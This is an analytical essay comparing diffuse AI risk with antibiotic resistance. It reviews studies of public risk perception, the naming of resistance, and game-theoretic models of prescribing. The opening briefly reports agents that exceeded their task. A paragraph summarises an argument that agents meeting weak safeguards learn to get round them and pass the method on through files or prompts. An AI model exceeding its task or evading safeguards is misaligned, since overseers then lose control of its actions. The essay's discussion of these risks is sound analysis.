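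However, an incident like this may do little to make people notice diffuse AI risk. It involved agents that exceeded their task, and people can learn little from it about the slow loss of public trust that Kasirzadeh describes or the gradual replacement of workers that worries Kulveit and colleagues. The typhoid outbreak in Pakistan was also striking, and it was much more closely connected to the underlying problem of antibiotic resistance. Chatham House adds that the chance to make new rules passes as attention shifts or another crisis begins. Incidents would therefore weaken the comparison only if concern about them spread to slower harms and lasted long enough to produce rules.

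Chassang also explicitly compares AI with antibiotic resistance, but the comparison concerns how AI agents adapt rather than how the public sees them. Doses of an antibiotic too weak to stop susceptible bacteria still favour resistant ones. Chassang suggests that agents that repeatedly meet weak safeguards can similarly learn to get round them, and can pass on the method in files or prompts much as bacteria exchange plasmids. Chassang acknowledges that the comparison is limited because agents, unlike bacteria, can plan ahead. Even if the comparison is right, it doesn't show whether people would notice the problem.

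AI risk and antibiotic resistance differ less in the public attention they have received than one might expect. In 2023, AI experts and public figures signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and the president of the European Commission quoted it within months. In 2014, the British prime minister, David Cameron, had likewise warned that antibiotic resistance could mean a return to "the dark ages of medicine". Publicity does not guarantee understanding, however. Most respondents in WHO's 2015 survey had heard of antibiotic resistance, but most also believed, wrongly, that it occurs when the body becomes resistant to antibiotics.

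The speed of AI progress could make it harder to overlook. The Centre for Future Generations, citing the evaluation group METR, reports that the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete on their own doubled every seven months over six years, a more than thousandfold increase. People who watch a tool change this much are unlikely to miss it. But a model may improve within months while its harmful effects on employment or trust take years to appear, just as penicillin cured patients within days but resistance took years to spread.

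The small number of AI companies has the clearest practical value, because a government that wanted to restrain AI would know whom to approach. A government that wants to reduce antibiotic use has to influence millions of prescribers, patients and farmers. But drug companies are also easy to identify, and that hasn't prevented overuse. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) argues that the spread of AI resembles climate change, in which many self-interested actors create risks that compound. A regulator can make a company fix a faulty model, but a model that works well may still do harm through how thousands of firms choose to use it.

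### Institutions rather than public opinion

Public beliefs about antibiotic resistance may matter little, just as airline passengers don't need to understand aerodynamics because engineers and regulators keep them safe. Early rules made penicillin a prescription drug regardless of what patients thought. According to MyJoyOnline, Denmark halved antibiotic use on farms without ruining its agriculture. Better sepsis care has held down deaths from resistance, and it hardly depended on patients knowing how bacteria evolve.

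Incentives also explain the shortage of new antibiotics. The NZ Herald reports that bringing one to market costs about US$1.5 billion, that health systems accustomed to cheap generics won't pay enough to make this profitable, and that investors have lost about US$4 billion on companies that tried. Even perfect public understanding of resistance would not change the economics unless voters also persuaded governments to pay more.

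The fullest argument that institutions can cope with AI is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to take decades. However fast AI methods improve, developers need time to turn them into products, people to learn to use them, and organisations to change how they work. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines.

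In dangerous uses, safety concerns slow adoption further. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulators to use the time that slow adoption gives them. Companies in many industries, including meatpacking and mining, competed by neglecting safety until rules made them bear the cost. After the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators added curbs that halt trading when prices move too sharply.

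Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will spread slowly, which leaves time to act before most of its use takes place. The creeping-crisis account is about harm that builds up slowly and is neglected for that reason, so the two arguments don't necessarily conflict. Antibiotics spread quickly after the 1940s, and most of the harm built up afterwards. AI could spread slowly and still cause harms that take further years to appear.

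Slow adoption also helps only if early uses reveal what is going wrong, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this doesn't always happen. When a self-driving car crashes, people can usually trace the cause, and the company's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media feeds do, and regulators have been slow to act on them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, and their argument is much less reassuring for the second group.

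Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, job losses, inequality and the erosion of trust deserve more attention than the risk of a sudden takeover. They think such harms could be extremely serious but are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. They blame these harms on the ordinary course of capitalism, whereas Kasirzadeh's account relies largely on attackers. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say they should have been clearer that resilience, meaning preparation to limit the damage from unforeseen problems, also applies to diffuse risks.

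*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a transformation can begin slowly and still be unlike any earlier one. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in the follow-up that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. That concession matters more now than in 2025, because AI does a growing share of the leading labs' research.

Institutions can also fail for reasons that have little to do with public understanding. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) argues that countries seeking growth won't accept rules that might slow it, and that rivals cannot trust one another to limit military AI. It concludes that rapid progress towards global rules may become possible only when the consequences of inaction become too serious.

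The claim that the public hardly matters is a reconstruction that goes further than its sources, none of which claims that public understanding is irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend improving people's knowledge of AI, and they note that a public backlash severely limited nuclear power in many countries. The MyJoyOnline article attributes the slow progress against resistance to a lack of will, which voters could help supply.

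### Where the views part

Much of this disagreement is about facts. Five questions separate the three views, and the answers may differ from one AI harm to another.

| Question | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|
| Do people underrate resistance because it is slow? | If so, gradual AI harms should suffer similar neglect. If the word "resistance" misleads people, or the remedies put them off, slowness may have little to do with it. |
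| Are both cases commons problems, in which each person gains by using a shared resource and all lose when everyone does so? | Researchers have modelled prescribing as a game of this kind. In such a game, people who fully understand the harm still have a reason to continue. |
| Are AI harms as hidden as resistance? | Time to adapt is useful only if people can see what is going wrong and what caused it. |
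| Does the public misread AI in a similar way? | The counterpart of thinking that correct use of antibiotics keeps a person safe would be thinking that AI harms only careless users. |
| Does better understanding change what people and governments do? | If it doesn't, correcting misconceptions will achieve little, and reformers should concentrate on rules and incentives. |

The last question limits what the fourth can show. A survey finding that people understand AI as poorly as they understand antibiotic resistance would be alarming only if better understanding would lead them to use AI differently or demand better rules. But even if understanding made no difference, governments might neglect both threats because attention fades after each incident and nobody is clearly responsible for acting. Resistance would then still be a warning, but about institutions rather than public beliefs.

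## Do people underrate resistance, and is slowness the reason?

The case for treating antibiotic resistance as a warning about AI combines three claims: people misjudge how many die of it, they worry less than the deaths warrant, and they do so because the threat is slow and many people share responsibility for it. Each claim needs its own evidence, because someone can be very worried without knowing the death toll, or worry too little for a different reason, such as the problem's confusing name. Only the claim about slowness and shared responsibility would carry over directly to diffuse AI risk, and it has the least evidence.

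### Guesses at the number of deaths

Smith, Buchan and Karki (2023), in *Skewed perception of personal behaviour as a contributor to antibiotic resistance*, surveyed 164 British adults who followed a link on social media, most of them in July 2020 and the rest in December 2021. Participants estimated the current number of deaths from antibiotic resistance worldwide by choosing one of four ranges: under 250,000, 250,000 to 500,000, 500,001 to a million, or over a million. The accepted figure was 700,000 a year, and 48 people (29.3%) chose the range that included it, slightly more than the 41 or so expected from random guessing.

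The accepted figure soon changed. By a 2022 estimate of 1.27 million attributable deaths, the people who had chosen the highest range were right, and the 48 with the "correct" answer had guessed too low.

Smith and colleagues asked participants how many deaths from resistance Public Health England expected by 2050, and the group's answers did not differ significantly from the official 10 million. This doesn't support the abstract's claim that participants underestimated future deaths as well as current ones. People who said they knew a lot about resistance did no better than those who said they knew nothing.

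Even so, the participants may not have known the figure. Their answers varied widely, and the instruction to answer to the nearest million hinted at its size. The right answer is also unclear. The 10 million is a yearly toll from the much criticised British review, but a participant could easily have read the question as asking for a total up to 2050. The later forecast from Naghavi and colleagues puts the toll for the single year far below 10 million and the total far above it.

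People evidently don't know how many die of resistant infections, but there is no good evidence that they consistently guess too low. Most probably couldn't say how many people die of diabetes either, so not knowing the total reveals little about how seriously they take resistance.

### Whether people worry too little

Smith and colleagues also asked participants whether resistance or another threat concerned them more. More people chose cancer than resistance, and the same was true of climate change. Slightly more chose resistance than diabetes, but that difference could be due to chance.

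People are right to rank cancer above resistance. Cancer killed close to 10 million people in 2020, about eight times the number of deaths attributable to resistance. Smith and colleagues accept that the ranking suggests a good understanding of present risks. They object because they think a participant's risk of dying from resistance in 2050 may be more than 40 times the risk from cancer. That ratio appears to rest on a projection of up to 444 million deaths a year from resistance, about seven times the number of people who now die each year from all causes. Under the forecast by Naghavi and colleagues, resistance would still kill far fewer people in 2050 than cancer does today.

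The comparison with climate change is harder to judge. Smith and colleagues compare a WHO estimate of 250,000 extra deaths a year from climate change by 2050 with the 700,000 from resistance, and conclude that the participants' concern doesn't reflect the actual risks. But people can worry about climate change for reasons other than deaths, such as floods, failed harvests and the loss of species. The question also didn't distinguish fear for oneself from concern about the world.

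In *Existing terminology related to antimicrobial resistance fails to evoke risk perceptions*, Krockow, Cheng and colleagues (2023) used larger samples of 237 Americans in May 2020 and 924 British adults in November 2021. The British sample was chosen to match the population by age, sex and ethnicity. Participants rated how risky 40 health terms seemed on a scale from 1 to 7. The terms included diseases such as cancer and Ebola, general dangers such as drought, and six names for resistance. In the British sample, cancer scored 6.65 and "AMR" scored 4.13, close to the bottom of the list.

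Krockow and colleagues conclude that the public's sense of risk is miscalibrated, because AMR ranked sixth of the 40 terms in worldwide deaths. They compare 4.95 million deaths *associated* with resistance in 2019 with 3.3 million deaths *attributable* to COVID-19 in 2020. Deaths attributable to resistance were well under half the COVID-19 figure. Resistance would probably rank lower by attributable deaths, though still above malaria, which kills roughly 600,000 people a year. So Krockow and colleagues have a point that people overrate malaria relative to resistance, but the size of the error depends on which deaths are counted.

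Worldwide deaths are also a strange standard for this task. Participants rated the risk they associated with a word, and Ebola kills about half of the people who catch it, so they could reasonably find the word alarming even though Ebola has killed far fewer people than resistance.

### How much depends on the name

The ratings varied greatly between names for largely the same problem. After a vocabulary test, participants also took a memory test, in which they had to pick the terms they had seen out of a longer list.

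| Name | Risk rating, US | Risk rating, UK | Share who remembered it, UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMR | 4.36 | 4.13 | 81% |
| Antimicrobial resistance | 4.85 | 4.93 | 83% |
| Bacterial resistance | 4.93 | 5.14 | 89% |
| Superbugs | 5.22 | 5.60 | 88% |
| Antibiotic resistance | 5.29 | 5.69 | 91% |
| Drug-resistant infections | 5.61 | 5.88 | 82% |

In the British sample, changing the name from "AMR" to "drug-resistant infections" closed about 70% of the gap with cancer. The threat was equally slow under both names, so slowness can't explain why they scored differently. At most, it could help explain why even the most alarming name scored lower than cancer.

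The score for "AMR" probably doesn't measure a judgement about risk, because at least 62% of the British participants must have answered "not sure". That was the label for 4, the middle of the scale. The British ratings of "AMR" had a mean 0.13 from 4 and a standard deviation of only 0.60, about half that of the other names. The average squared distance of a rating from 4 was therefore 0.60² + 0.13², or about 0.38. Anyone who chose a number other than 4 was at least one point away, so at most 38% can have done so.

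Krockow and colleagues dismiss this problem because only about 6% of all the British ratings fell on the middle value. But that figure covers 40 terms, most of them familiar words. For "AMR", the low score mainly shows that people didn't know what the letters meant, which fits WHO's 2015 survey, where few respondents had heard of the abbreviation.

*Differing terminology used to describe antimicrobial resistance can influence comprehension* (Grailey, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 experiment that tested names more directly. The researchers randomly assigned 4,296 British adults to see one of four posters. The posters had the same text, which explained the problem and described it as urgent, but different titles: "Antimicrobial Resistance – AMR", "Superbugs", "Antibiotic Resistance" or "The Antibiotic Crisis". Participants then said whether they agreed with five statements,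 for example that the problem was urgent or could affect their own health.

Agreement averaged 81.0% under the "AMR" title and 86.3% under "Antibiotic Resistance", with the other two titles in between. These figures suggest that the public takes resistance seriously, although agreeing with a poster one has just read takes little conviction, and one of the five statements was about understanding the term. The name made a much bigger difference among the 594 people who had not heard of the problem before, whose agreement was 59.2% under "AMR" and 76.6% under "Antibiotic Resistance".

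"Antibiotic resistance" worked better than "AMR" in both studies, but the results for "superbugs" differed. Krockow and colleagues found "superbugs" easier to remember than "AMR". In Grailey and colleagues' poster experiment, 65.4% correctly remembered the title and content under "Superbugs", compared with 72.0% under "AMR". Krockow's participants had to recognise a word in a list, whereas Grailey's had to recall a poster's title and message. "Superbugs" may be a striking word that people don't readily connect with antibiotics. Grailey and colleagues did not test "drug-resistant infections", the most alarming name in the earlier study, because the members of the public who helped design the experiment didn't favour it.

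The name also had a smaller effect in the poster experiment, probably because every poster explained what the name meant. An opaque name seems to do the most harm when nobody has explained it. It would therefore be a serious obstacle to public attention but would do little to explain any neglect among people who already understand the problem.

The evidence is less clear on which features of a name matter. Krockow and colleagues found that people who considered a name familiar, easy to process or easy to pronounce tended to rate it as riskier. Together with concreteness, these features accounted for only 6% to 13% of the variation in ratings of the two best names. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about resistance will have read more about it. An earlier experiment by Song and Schwarz, which Krockow and colleagues cite, found that food additives seem riskier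 when their names are *hard* to pronounce.

### A cause of death without patients of its own

When resistance makes drugs fail, the patient's diagnosis is still pneumonia or an infected wound, not resistance. People may worry less about a danger when they can't name anyone who has suffered from it. Of the 237 Dutch medical students in an experiment by Vonken, Candel and colleagues (*The effect of narratives on perceived antibacterial resistance susceptibility*, 2026), only 17 gave an example of resistance from their personal lives, although most had come across it in their work or education.

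The ratings of names give this explanation modest support. "Drug-resistant infections", which names an illness, scored 0.19 points higher than "antibiotic resistance" in the British sample. But neither "antibiotic resistance" nor "antimicrobial resistance" names an illness, and the first scored 0.76 points higher than the second, so plain wording apparently mattered more than naming an illness.

Without a disease label, resistance also loses attention to other risks. According to Krockow and colleagues, sepsis has taken up media coverage that resistance might have received, because stories about sepsis are easier to follow. The two often cause the same deaths, but when a patient dies of sepsis that didn't respond to antibiotics, the headline will usually mention only sepsis. COVID-19 also drew attention away from resistance. Krockow and colleagues and Smith and colleagues both collected their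 data during the pandemic, so they may have found less concern than they would have in an ordinary year.

Diarrhoea fits poorly with several of these explanations. The word is familiar, and more than 96% of the British participants remembered it. The illness is unmistakable and strikes quickly, and diarrhoeal diseases kill around a million people a year, many of them young children in poor countries. Yet "diarrhoea" was among the three lowest-rated terms, along with "AMR" and "chicken pox". British adults know diarrhoea as a brief nuisance, and they seem to have rated it by how it affects people like them. Some of the low concern about resistance may come from the same way of judging risk, rather than from its name or its slowness.

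### Delay and distance

Slowness could reduce concern because the harm comes long after the act that contributed to it, or because it grows too gradually for anyone to notice. Economists describe the effect of delay with a discount rate, the percentage by which people value a benefit or harm less for each year they have to wait. Typical rates for health are between 3% and 6% a year, according to *Challenges for Economic Evaluation of Health Care Strategies to Contain Antimicrobial Resistance*. A death in 2050 counts about half as much as a death in 2026 at a rate of 3%, and about a quarter as much at 6%.

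That is a large reduction, but it applies only to future deaths. Discounting gives no reason to ignore the people whom resistance already kills. Discounting could explain indifference to current deaths only if people wrongly thought that all the deaths were in the future. Campaigns that warn of a coming "post-antibiotic era" may encourage that mistake.

Discounting is a better explanation for why a patient takes an unnecessary antibiotic. *Antibiotikaeinsatz*, a German review of the psychology of antibiotic use (Böhm, Gross and colleagues, 2026), lists present bias among the causes of misuse. Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to immediate benefits, such as a quick recovery. The explanation is plausible, but the review supports it by citing a general economics paper from 1999, which did not measure how people discount resistance.

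Delay is one form of what psychologists call psychological distance, the feeling that something is remote from oneself. An event can also feel distant because it happens elsewhere, happens to other people, or seems hypothetical, meaning unlikely or imaginary. Zhou, Chen and colleagues, in *Examining the Effect of Multidimensional Distances on Antibiotic Risk Awareness*, varied how distant an antibiotic risk was in time and place and how hypothetical it seemed. In a version with 401 participants, hypothetical distance stood out, rather than time or place. If this result holds up, whether a threat seems real matters more than when it will arrive. However, with about 200 people on each side of a comparison, the experiment could have missed a small effect of delay.

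On a scale from 1 to 7, students surveyed by Vonken and colleagues rated susceptibility to resistance at 5.75 for patients abroad, 5.67 for their own patients and 4.91 for themselves. These ratings may be accurate, since a healthy Dutch student runs less risk than a hospital patient and resistance is less common in the Netherlands than in many other countries. They also fit the familiar belief that bad things happen to others. *Public awareness and individual responsibility needed for judicious use of antibiotics* reports that people in Swedish focus groups were also more convinced that resistance was severe than that it would affect them.

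In the poster experiment, agreement under the "AMR" title was 85.9% among people aged 55 and over and 73.9% among those aged 18 to 24, even though young people will live through more of the future harm. Older people have had more infections and are more vulnerable to them now, which suggests that experience of illness affects concern more than how much of the future someone expects to see. The pattern could also arise because young people discount the future heavily.

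Researchers also disagree about whether stories set in the future make people care less. *Does antibiotic awareness campaigns exposure decrease intention to demand antibiotic treatment?*, a study of parents in Western Australia, argues that talk of an apocalypse could make resistance feel more distant. Sirota and Juanchich (2024), in *Seeing an apocalyptic post-antibiotic future lowers antibiotics expectations and requests*, tested such a story on 378 mostly young British participants. Some watched a film about a father trying to protect his daughter from an untreatable infection, and the others watched a science-fiction film unrelated to antibiotics. Those who saw the father's story were afterwards less inclined to expect antibiotics for a viral ear infection, so a vivid story can apparently influence people even when it is set in the future.

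Climate change is the hardest case for the view that slowness causes neglect. It builds up over decades from the acts of billions of people, but participants in Smith and colleagues' survey were more concerned about it than about resistance. Slowness may reduce concern about both, but something else must explain the difference, perhaps decades of news coverage and visible disasters such as wildfires. The Swedish participants used climate change as a metaphor to explain that resistance emerges slowly, which suggests that slow threats can become well known.

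Research on climate change partly supports the distance explanation. *Climate Change From a Distance* cites several studies in which people who saw climate change as more distant were less concerned. But *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior* finds little evidence that making climate change feel closer is enough to change what people do, and notes that much of the support for the distance explanation is correlational. People may instead see a problem as distant because they aren't worried about it.

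### Responsibility shared with others

People may also care less about a harm when they can't see their own contribution to it. Vonken and colleagues came across this difficulty by accident when they asked a third of their students to write a short message describing how their own mistake had made resistance worse. Only 41 of the 80 messages mentioned an increase in resistance, although the instructions asked for this, and 11 mentioned no consequences. Many students wrote instead about a patient who suffered mild harm.

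Vonken and colleagues point out that in the Netherlands one professional's action rarely leads directly to more resistance, so a realistic story about it is hard to write. The students' difficulty was therefore not a sign of ignorance. The experienced orthopaedic professionals in *How Dutch orthopedic healthcare professionals perceive antibiotic resistance* also saw the causes as mostly external and thought the most effective action was up to others.

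But people can care about a harm without seeing their own part in it. *Do individual or societal consequences matter more?* (Sievert, Eitze and Betsch, 2026) compared concern for oneself with concern for society in three experiments with 3,057 British women. Participants imagined seeing a doctor about a mild urinary infection. The doctor told some of them that antibiotics can disturb their own gut bacteria, and told others that overuse causes resistance and makes the drugs less effective for everyone. A control group heard neither warning.

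The warning about resistance reduced people's expectation of receiving antibiotics by 0.35 standard deviations, and the warning about their own gut reduced it by 0.33. If people gave little weight to harms they share with others, the resistance warning should have had much less effect than the personal one. Sievert and colleagues caution that the warnings also differed in other ways, such as how soon the harm would occur and how concrete it sounded. Participants also only had to imagine having an infection, which makes it easy to be considerate.

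Clear wording mattered here as well. In the first of the three experiments, the warning about the gut had no significant effect. Thirty women from the target group then read it and found it too technical and abstract. A simpler version worked in the next two experiments.

Other studies also suggest that people care about harm to others. In *Testing Different Message Styles about Unnecessary Antibiotics Using an Online Platform*, a message about harm to society increased concern about resistance, but only in an exploratory analysis, and none of the preregistered hypotheses were supported. *An Effort Worth Making* reports that Swedish focus groups saw preserving antibiotics for present and future patients as a moral duty. When many people share a harm, their sense of their own part in it therefore seems to weaken more than their concern about it.

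### What each explanation predicts for AI

If an obscure name is the main reason for low concern about antimicrobial resistance, diffuse AI risk probably has the same problem. Almost everyone has heard of AI, but "AI" is the counterpart of "antibiotic", a familiar word that most people associate with something useful. The counterparts of "antimicrobial resistance" are terms such as "gradual disempowerment" and "accumulative existential risk", and many people asked to rate how risky these sound would probably answer "not sure". The obscure name is also the most hopeful explanation for low concern, because a plainer name and a short description would then solve much of the problem.

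Another possible explanation is that resistance has no disease label. A death from resistance appears in the records as a death from cancer or pneumonia, and harm from AI could likewise appear under other names. A firm that replaces its staff with AI one position at a time may call it a reorganisation. Someone who no longer trusts any news source isn't an identifiable victim of AI, even if synthetic media helped cause the distrust. If this explanation is right, people would worry about AI harms that have recognisable victims, such as fraud with a cloned voice, and overlook the rest even if they knew the technology well.

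Stories about a sudden AI takeover or a cyberattack could draw attention away from diffuse AI risk, as sepsis has from antibiotic resistance, because the related danger is easier to describe. People would then worry about AI but pay little attention to its gradual harms. Surveys could test this by asking about sudden and gradual harms separately, before and after a major incident.

If delay is what makes people underrate a risk, they should take job losses within five years more seriously than a decline in democratic control over fifty years. But the experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests that people may discount a risk more for seeming hypothetical than for being far off. Scenarios such as Kasirzadeh's are still hypothetical, so people could take diffuse AI risk less seriously than resistance, even if its harms arrived sooner.

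If the shared-responsibility explanation also applies to AI, people may sincerely worry about AI and still see no connection with how they use it. A familiar name wouldn't help, because it would still be hard to trace a large harm back to a small act. An office worker who has a chatbot draft a report would find it as hard as the Dutch students did to write a believable story in which that act does damage. The worker might also be right that almost nothing would change if only they stopped.

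## Is it a commons problem in both cases?

An office worker may be right to think that nothing would change if they alone stopped using AI, and a patient may be right to think the same about antibiotics. If antibiotic overuse is mainly a commons problem, in which people have a reason to continue even when they understand the harm, then the mistaken belief that the body becomes resistant, rather than the bacteria, explains little of the overuse. The comparison with AI would then depend on whether people who use AI are also depleting something they share.

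Colman, Krockow and colleagues (2019), in *Medical prescribing and antibiotic resistance*, cite a survey in which 96% of 1,530 American infectious disease professionals thought that over-prescription could lead to a "tragedy of the commons". The ecologist Garrett Hardin made this phrase famous in 1968 with the example of herders who share a pasture. Each herder keeps all the profit from an extra cow but bears only a fraction of the damage, so the herders keep adding cows until they ruin the pasture. Colman and colleagues set out to prove that prescribing works the same way.

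### The prescribing game

The players in Colman and colleagues' game are doctors whose patients have symptoms of a bacterial infection that no test has confirmed. Each doctor prescribes antibiotics with probability p. A share q of all such patients receives them, and φ is the probability that a patient has a bacterial infection. Colman and colleagues assume that doctors care only about their own patients, and that antibiotics make no important difference to anyone without a bacterial infection.

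Colman and colleagues set the risk of serious illness from a bacterial infection at 1 for an untreated patient and q for a treated one. The value of q is 0 when hardly anyone takes antibiotics, because the drugs then work perfectly, and 1 when everyone takes them, because resistance has made them useless. The average risk among a doctor's patients is φ[pq + (1 − p)]. Doctors want this risk to be low, so their payoff is its negative, φ[p(1 − q) − 1].

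The table gives the payoffs when half of the patients have bacterial infections (φ = 0.5). Numbers closer to zero mean less illness.

| Share of all patients treated (q) | Doctor treats everyone | Doctor treats half | Doctor treats no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.375 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | −0.45 | −0.475 | −0.5 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Treating everyone gives a doctor −0.5q and treating no one gives −0.5, so treating everyone is better as long as the drugs still work at all. If every doctor reasons this way, q rises to 1 and they all get −0.5, the same as if antibiotics didn't exist. If they all treated half of their patients, each would get −0.375, which means a quarter less illness. But one doctor could then get −0.25 by switching to treating everyone, so the restraint is hard to maintain.

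The best shared level of prescribing is one half, because the payoff is φ[q(1 − q) − 1] when all doctors behave alike, and q(1 − q) is largest at q = 1/2. Colman and colleagues also model doctors who gradually adopt whichever policy gives better results. Prescribing then grows at the rate φq(1 − q)², which is fastest when a third of patients receive antibiotics. Growth slows after that as the drugs lose their effect, but prescribing never declines. They call universal prescribing a strict equilibrium, which is slightly too strong, since treating and not treating give the same result once q reaches 1. But if some doctors hold back, treating gives the better result again.

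Oddly, it is best in the game to treat half the patients whether 90% or only 5% of them have bacterial infections, because the doctors cannot tell which patients do. Real doctors partly can, and we can use the same payoffs to calculate how much that matters, although Colman and colleagues don't do so. If half the patients had bacterial infections (φ = 0.5) and a perfect test existed, doctors would treat only the infected half, and the payoff would improve to −0.25. The dilemma would disappear, because no doctor would gain by treating anyone else and treating fewer would make matters worse. If 80% had bacterial infections, however, the best shared policy would leave three in eight of the infected patients untreated even with a perfect test, and each doctor would again have a reason to break that policy.

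Foster and Grundmann (2006), in *Do We Need to Put Society First?*, also distinguish waste from a true dilemma. Better diagnostic tests and campaigns against antibiotics for colds reduce use that helps nobody, but they can lower use only to the level that is best for individual patients. If the best level for society is lower still, protecting the drugs would mean leaving some people with mild bacterial infections untreated, or reserving certain drugs for dangerous infections. Foster and Grundmann thought there was too little evidence on the social harm of resistance to know how far apart the two levels are.

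The distinction matters for the comparison with AI because understanding helps with waste but not with a true commons dilemma. Learning that antibiotics don't work on viruses gives a patient a selfish reason not to take them for a cold, but no amount of knowledge about bacteria gives that kind of reason to someone with a painful ear infection that would probably clear up by itself in a few days.

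### How useless the drugs would have to become

The prescribing game assumes that universal use would make antibiotics worthless. Colman and colleagues also consider a milder version in which, if everyone took antibiotics, a treated patient's risk would be kq rather than q, where k is between 0 and 1. With k = 0.8, for example, the patient would still run 80% of the untreated risk. They first say that this would not drastically change their results. But in discussing the limits of the game, they show that there is no tragedy of the commons when k is below a half, because universal treatment is then best for everyone.

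They don't give a formula for the best shared level, but one follows from their payoffs. When all doctors behave alike, the payoff is φ(q − kq² − 1), which is largest at q = 1/(2k). The results for φ = 0.5 are:

| Risk left under universal use (k) | Best share to treat | Payoff at the best share | Payoff if doctors treat everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −0.375 | −0.5 |
| 0.8 | 62.5% | −0.344 | −0.4 |
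| 0.6 | 83.3% | −0.292 | −0.3 |
| 0.5 or less | 100% | −0.25 at k = 0.5 | the same |

The dilemma weakens quickly as k falls. At k = 0.8, selfish prescribing does less than half as much harm as it does at k = 1, and at k = 0.6 it does almost none. Under this formula, the severity of the commons problem varies by drug and bacterium. Doctors had to stop routinely treating gonorrhoea with penicillin, but after about eighty years of use it still works against the bacterium that causes strep throat.

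A low k may not last, though. Resistance accumulates, so a drug that still works well under heavy use may already be starting to lose its effect. The game has no such delay, since its risk depends only on how many patients are taking antibiotics now. New drugs and good hospital hygiene help keep k low. Foster and Grundmann hope that investment in both might make the dilemma mild enough to ignore, but they doubt that it would remove the dilemma.

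In some places, people use too few antibiotics rather than too many. *Understanding antimicrobial use in subsistence farmers in Chikwawa District Malawi* describes a British campaign picture of antibiotic capsules mixed into a bowl of sweets, which circulated on WhatsApp in Malawi in 2018. One of the researchers had spent the previous week hearing about extreme scarcity from health workers and residents in rural Chikwawa, where some families had to choose between a meal and the fare to the clinic. In the prescribing game, this is a case where q is well below the shared optimum and more treatment would leave everyone better off.

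### When treatment also protects other people

Colman and colleagues leave out the benefit that a patient cured by antibiotics stops infecting others. Porco, Gao and colleagues (2012) include it in *When Does Overuse of Antibiotics Become a Tragedy of the Commons?* and find that overuse often isn't a tragedy. In their simpler model, people are healthy, infected with a treatable strain or infected with a resistant one, and each person chooses the amount of treatment that keeps them healthy for the most time. Treatment makes resistant infections more common, but the fall in treatable infections makes up for this. The selfish choice never harms society as long as the resistant strain spreads no more easily than the treatable one.

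A tragedy of the commons becomes possible when Porco and colleagues add to their model a mild stage of infection that can become severe. In this version, people want to avoid severe illness and choose whether to treat mild infections. Treating early carries a risk for the patient, because if resistance develops during treatment, the drug will no longer help when the illness gets worse. The outcome depends on how often resistance develops during treatment and how easily resistant strains spread.

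If resistance often develops but seldom spreads, treating a mild infection is bad for the patient and good for everyone else. If it often develops and also spreads easily, treatment is bad for both, and a well-informed patient would refuse it. The tragedy of the commons arises when resistance seldom develops in any one patient but spreads easily once it exists, because the patient then gets most of the benefit and other people get most of the harm. In one numerical example, the share of the population with severe illness ranges from 27% to 34% as treatment of mild infections becomes more common. A resistant strain that spreads almost as well as the treatable one can replace it completely, after which more treatment makes no difference to anyone. In another example, this happens once the resistant strain is more than 91% as transmissible as the treatable one.

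These numbers illustrate a mechanism and don't describe any particular disease. The model also leaves out antibiotics given for viral infections, since every treated patient in it has an infection that the drug could in principle cure. Still, in both papers the commons problem arises only under certain conditions. For Colman and colleagues, the loss of effectiveness must be large, and for Porco and colleagues, resistance must rarely develop in the treated patient but spread to others once it does. Many hospital infections probably meet the second condition, because plasmids and established strains carry resistance from patient to patient. Tuberculosis fits less well, since patients who interrupt treatment can make their own infection resistant.

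### Whether patients want restraint

Both games describe what purely self-interested players would do. Ito and colleagues asked what people want, reasoning that patients now have more say in their treatment and are players too. They surveyed 41,978 people through commercial online panels in Japan, the United States, Britain, Sweden, Taiwan, Australia, Brazil and Russia.

Respondents chose between two imaginary AI doctors for themselves, relatives, children, a partner, a friend and a stranger. "Individual precedence AI" prescribes whatever might protect the patient, including antibiotics against unlikely infections, without considering resistance. "World precedence AI" tries to minimise deaths from resistance and withholds antibiotics for unlikely infections. Ito and colleagues then grouped respondents by their choices for themselves and for a stranger.

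| Doctor chosen for oneself | Doctor chosen for a stranger | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves the patient | Serves the patient | 47.4% (Britain) | 67.0% (Russia) |
| Serves the patient | Serves society | 14.5% (Brazil) | 27.5% (Japan) |
| Serves society | Serves society | 14.0% (Russia) | 28.9% (Brazil) |
| Serves society | Serves the patient | 3.0% | 5.3% |

A herder who fully understood the pasture and cared only about their own cows would want every other herder to keep fewer. The equivalent here is to want restraint for strangers but not for oneself, and only a minority of respondents did. Most wanted the patient-serving doctor for everyone. Ito and colleagues first describe this as ignorance of resistance, but later suggest that these people respect a stranger's health as the stranger's own business. The survey results are consistent with both explanations, and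 also with the widespread view that a doctor should never sacrifice the patient in the room.

Attitudes to AI may also have affected the answers. Ito and colleagues acknowledge that these attitudes differ between countries, and suggest that a future survey could describe human physicians instead. A general distrust of AI can't explain the choice between two AI doctors. But people may dislike a machine that weighs their life against the world's more than they would dislike a cautious family doctor, which would raise the share choosing the one that serves the patient. The survey is therefore better evidence for a difference in how people treat themselves and strangers than for the number of people who accept restraint.

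The answers also look more like loyalty than simple selfishness. In five of the eight places, respondents were less willing to accept the society-serving doctor for their children than for themselves. Colman and colleagues make a similar assumption in their game, where doctors overprescribe because they put their own patients first.

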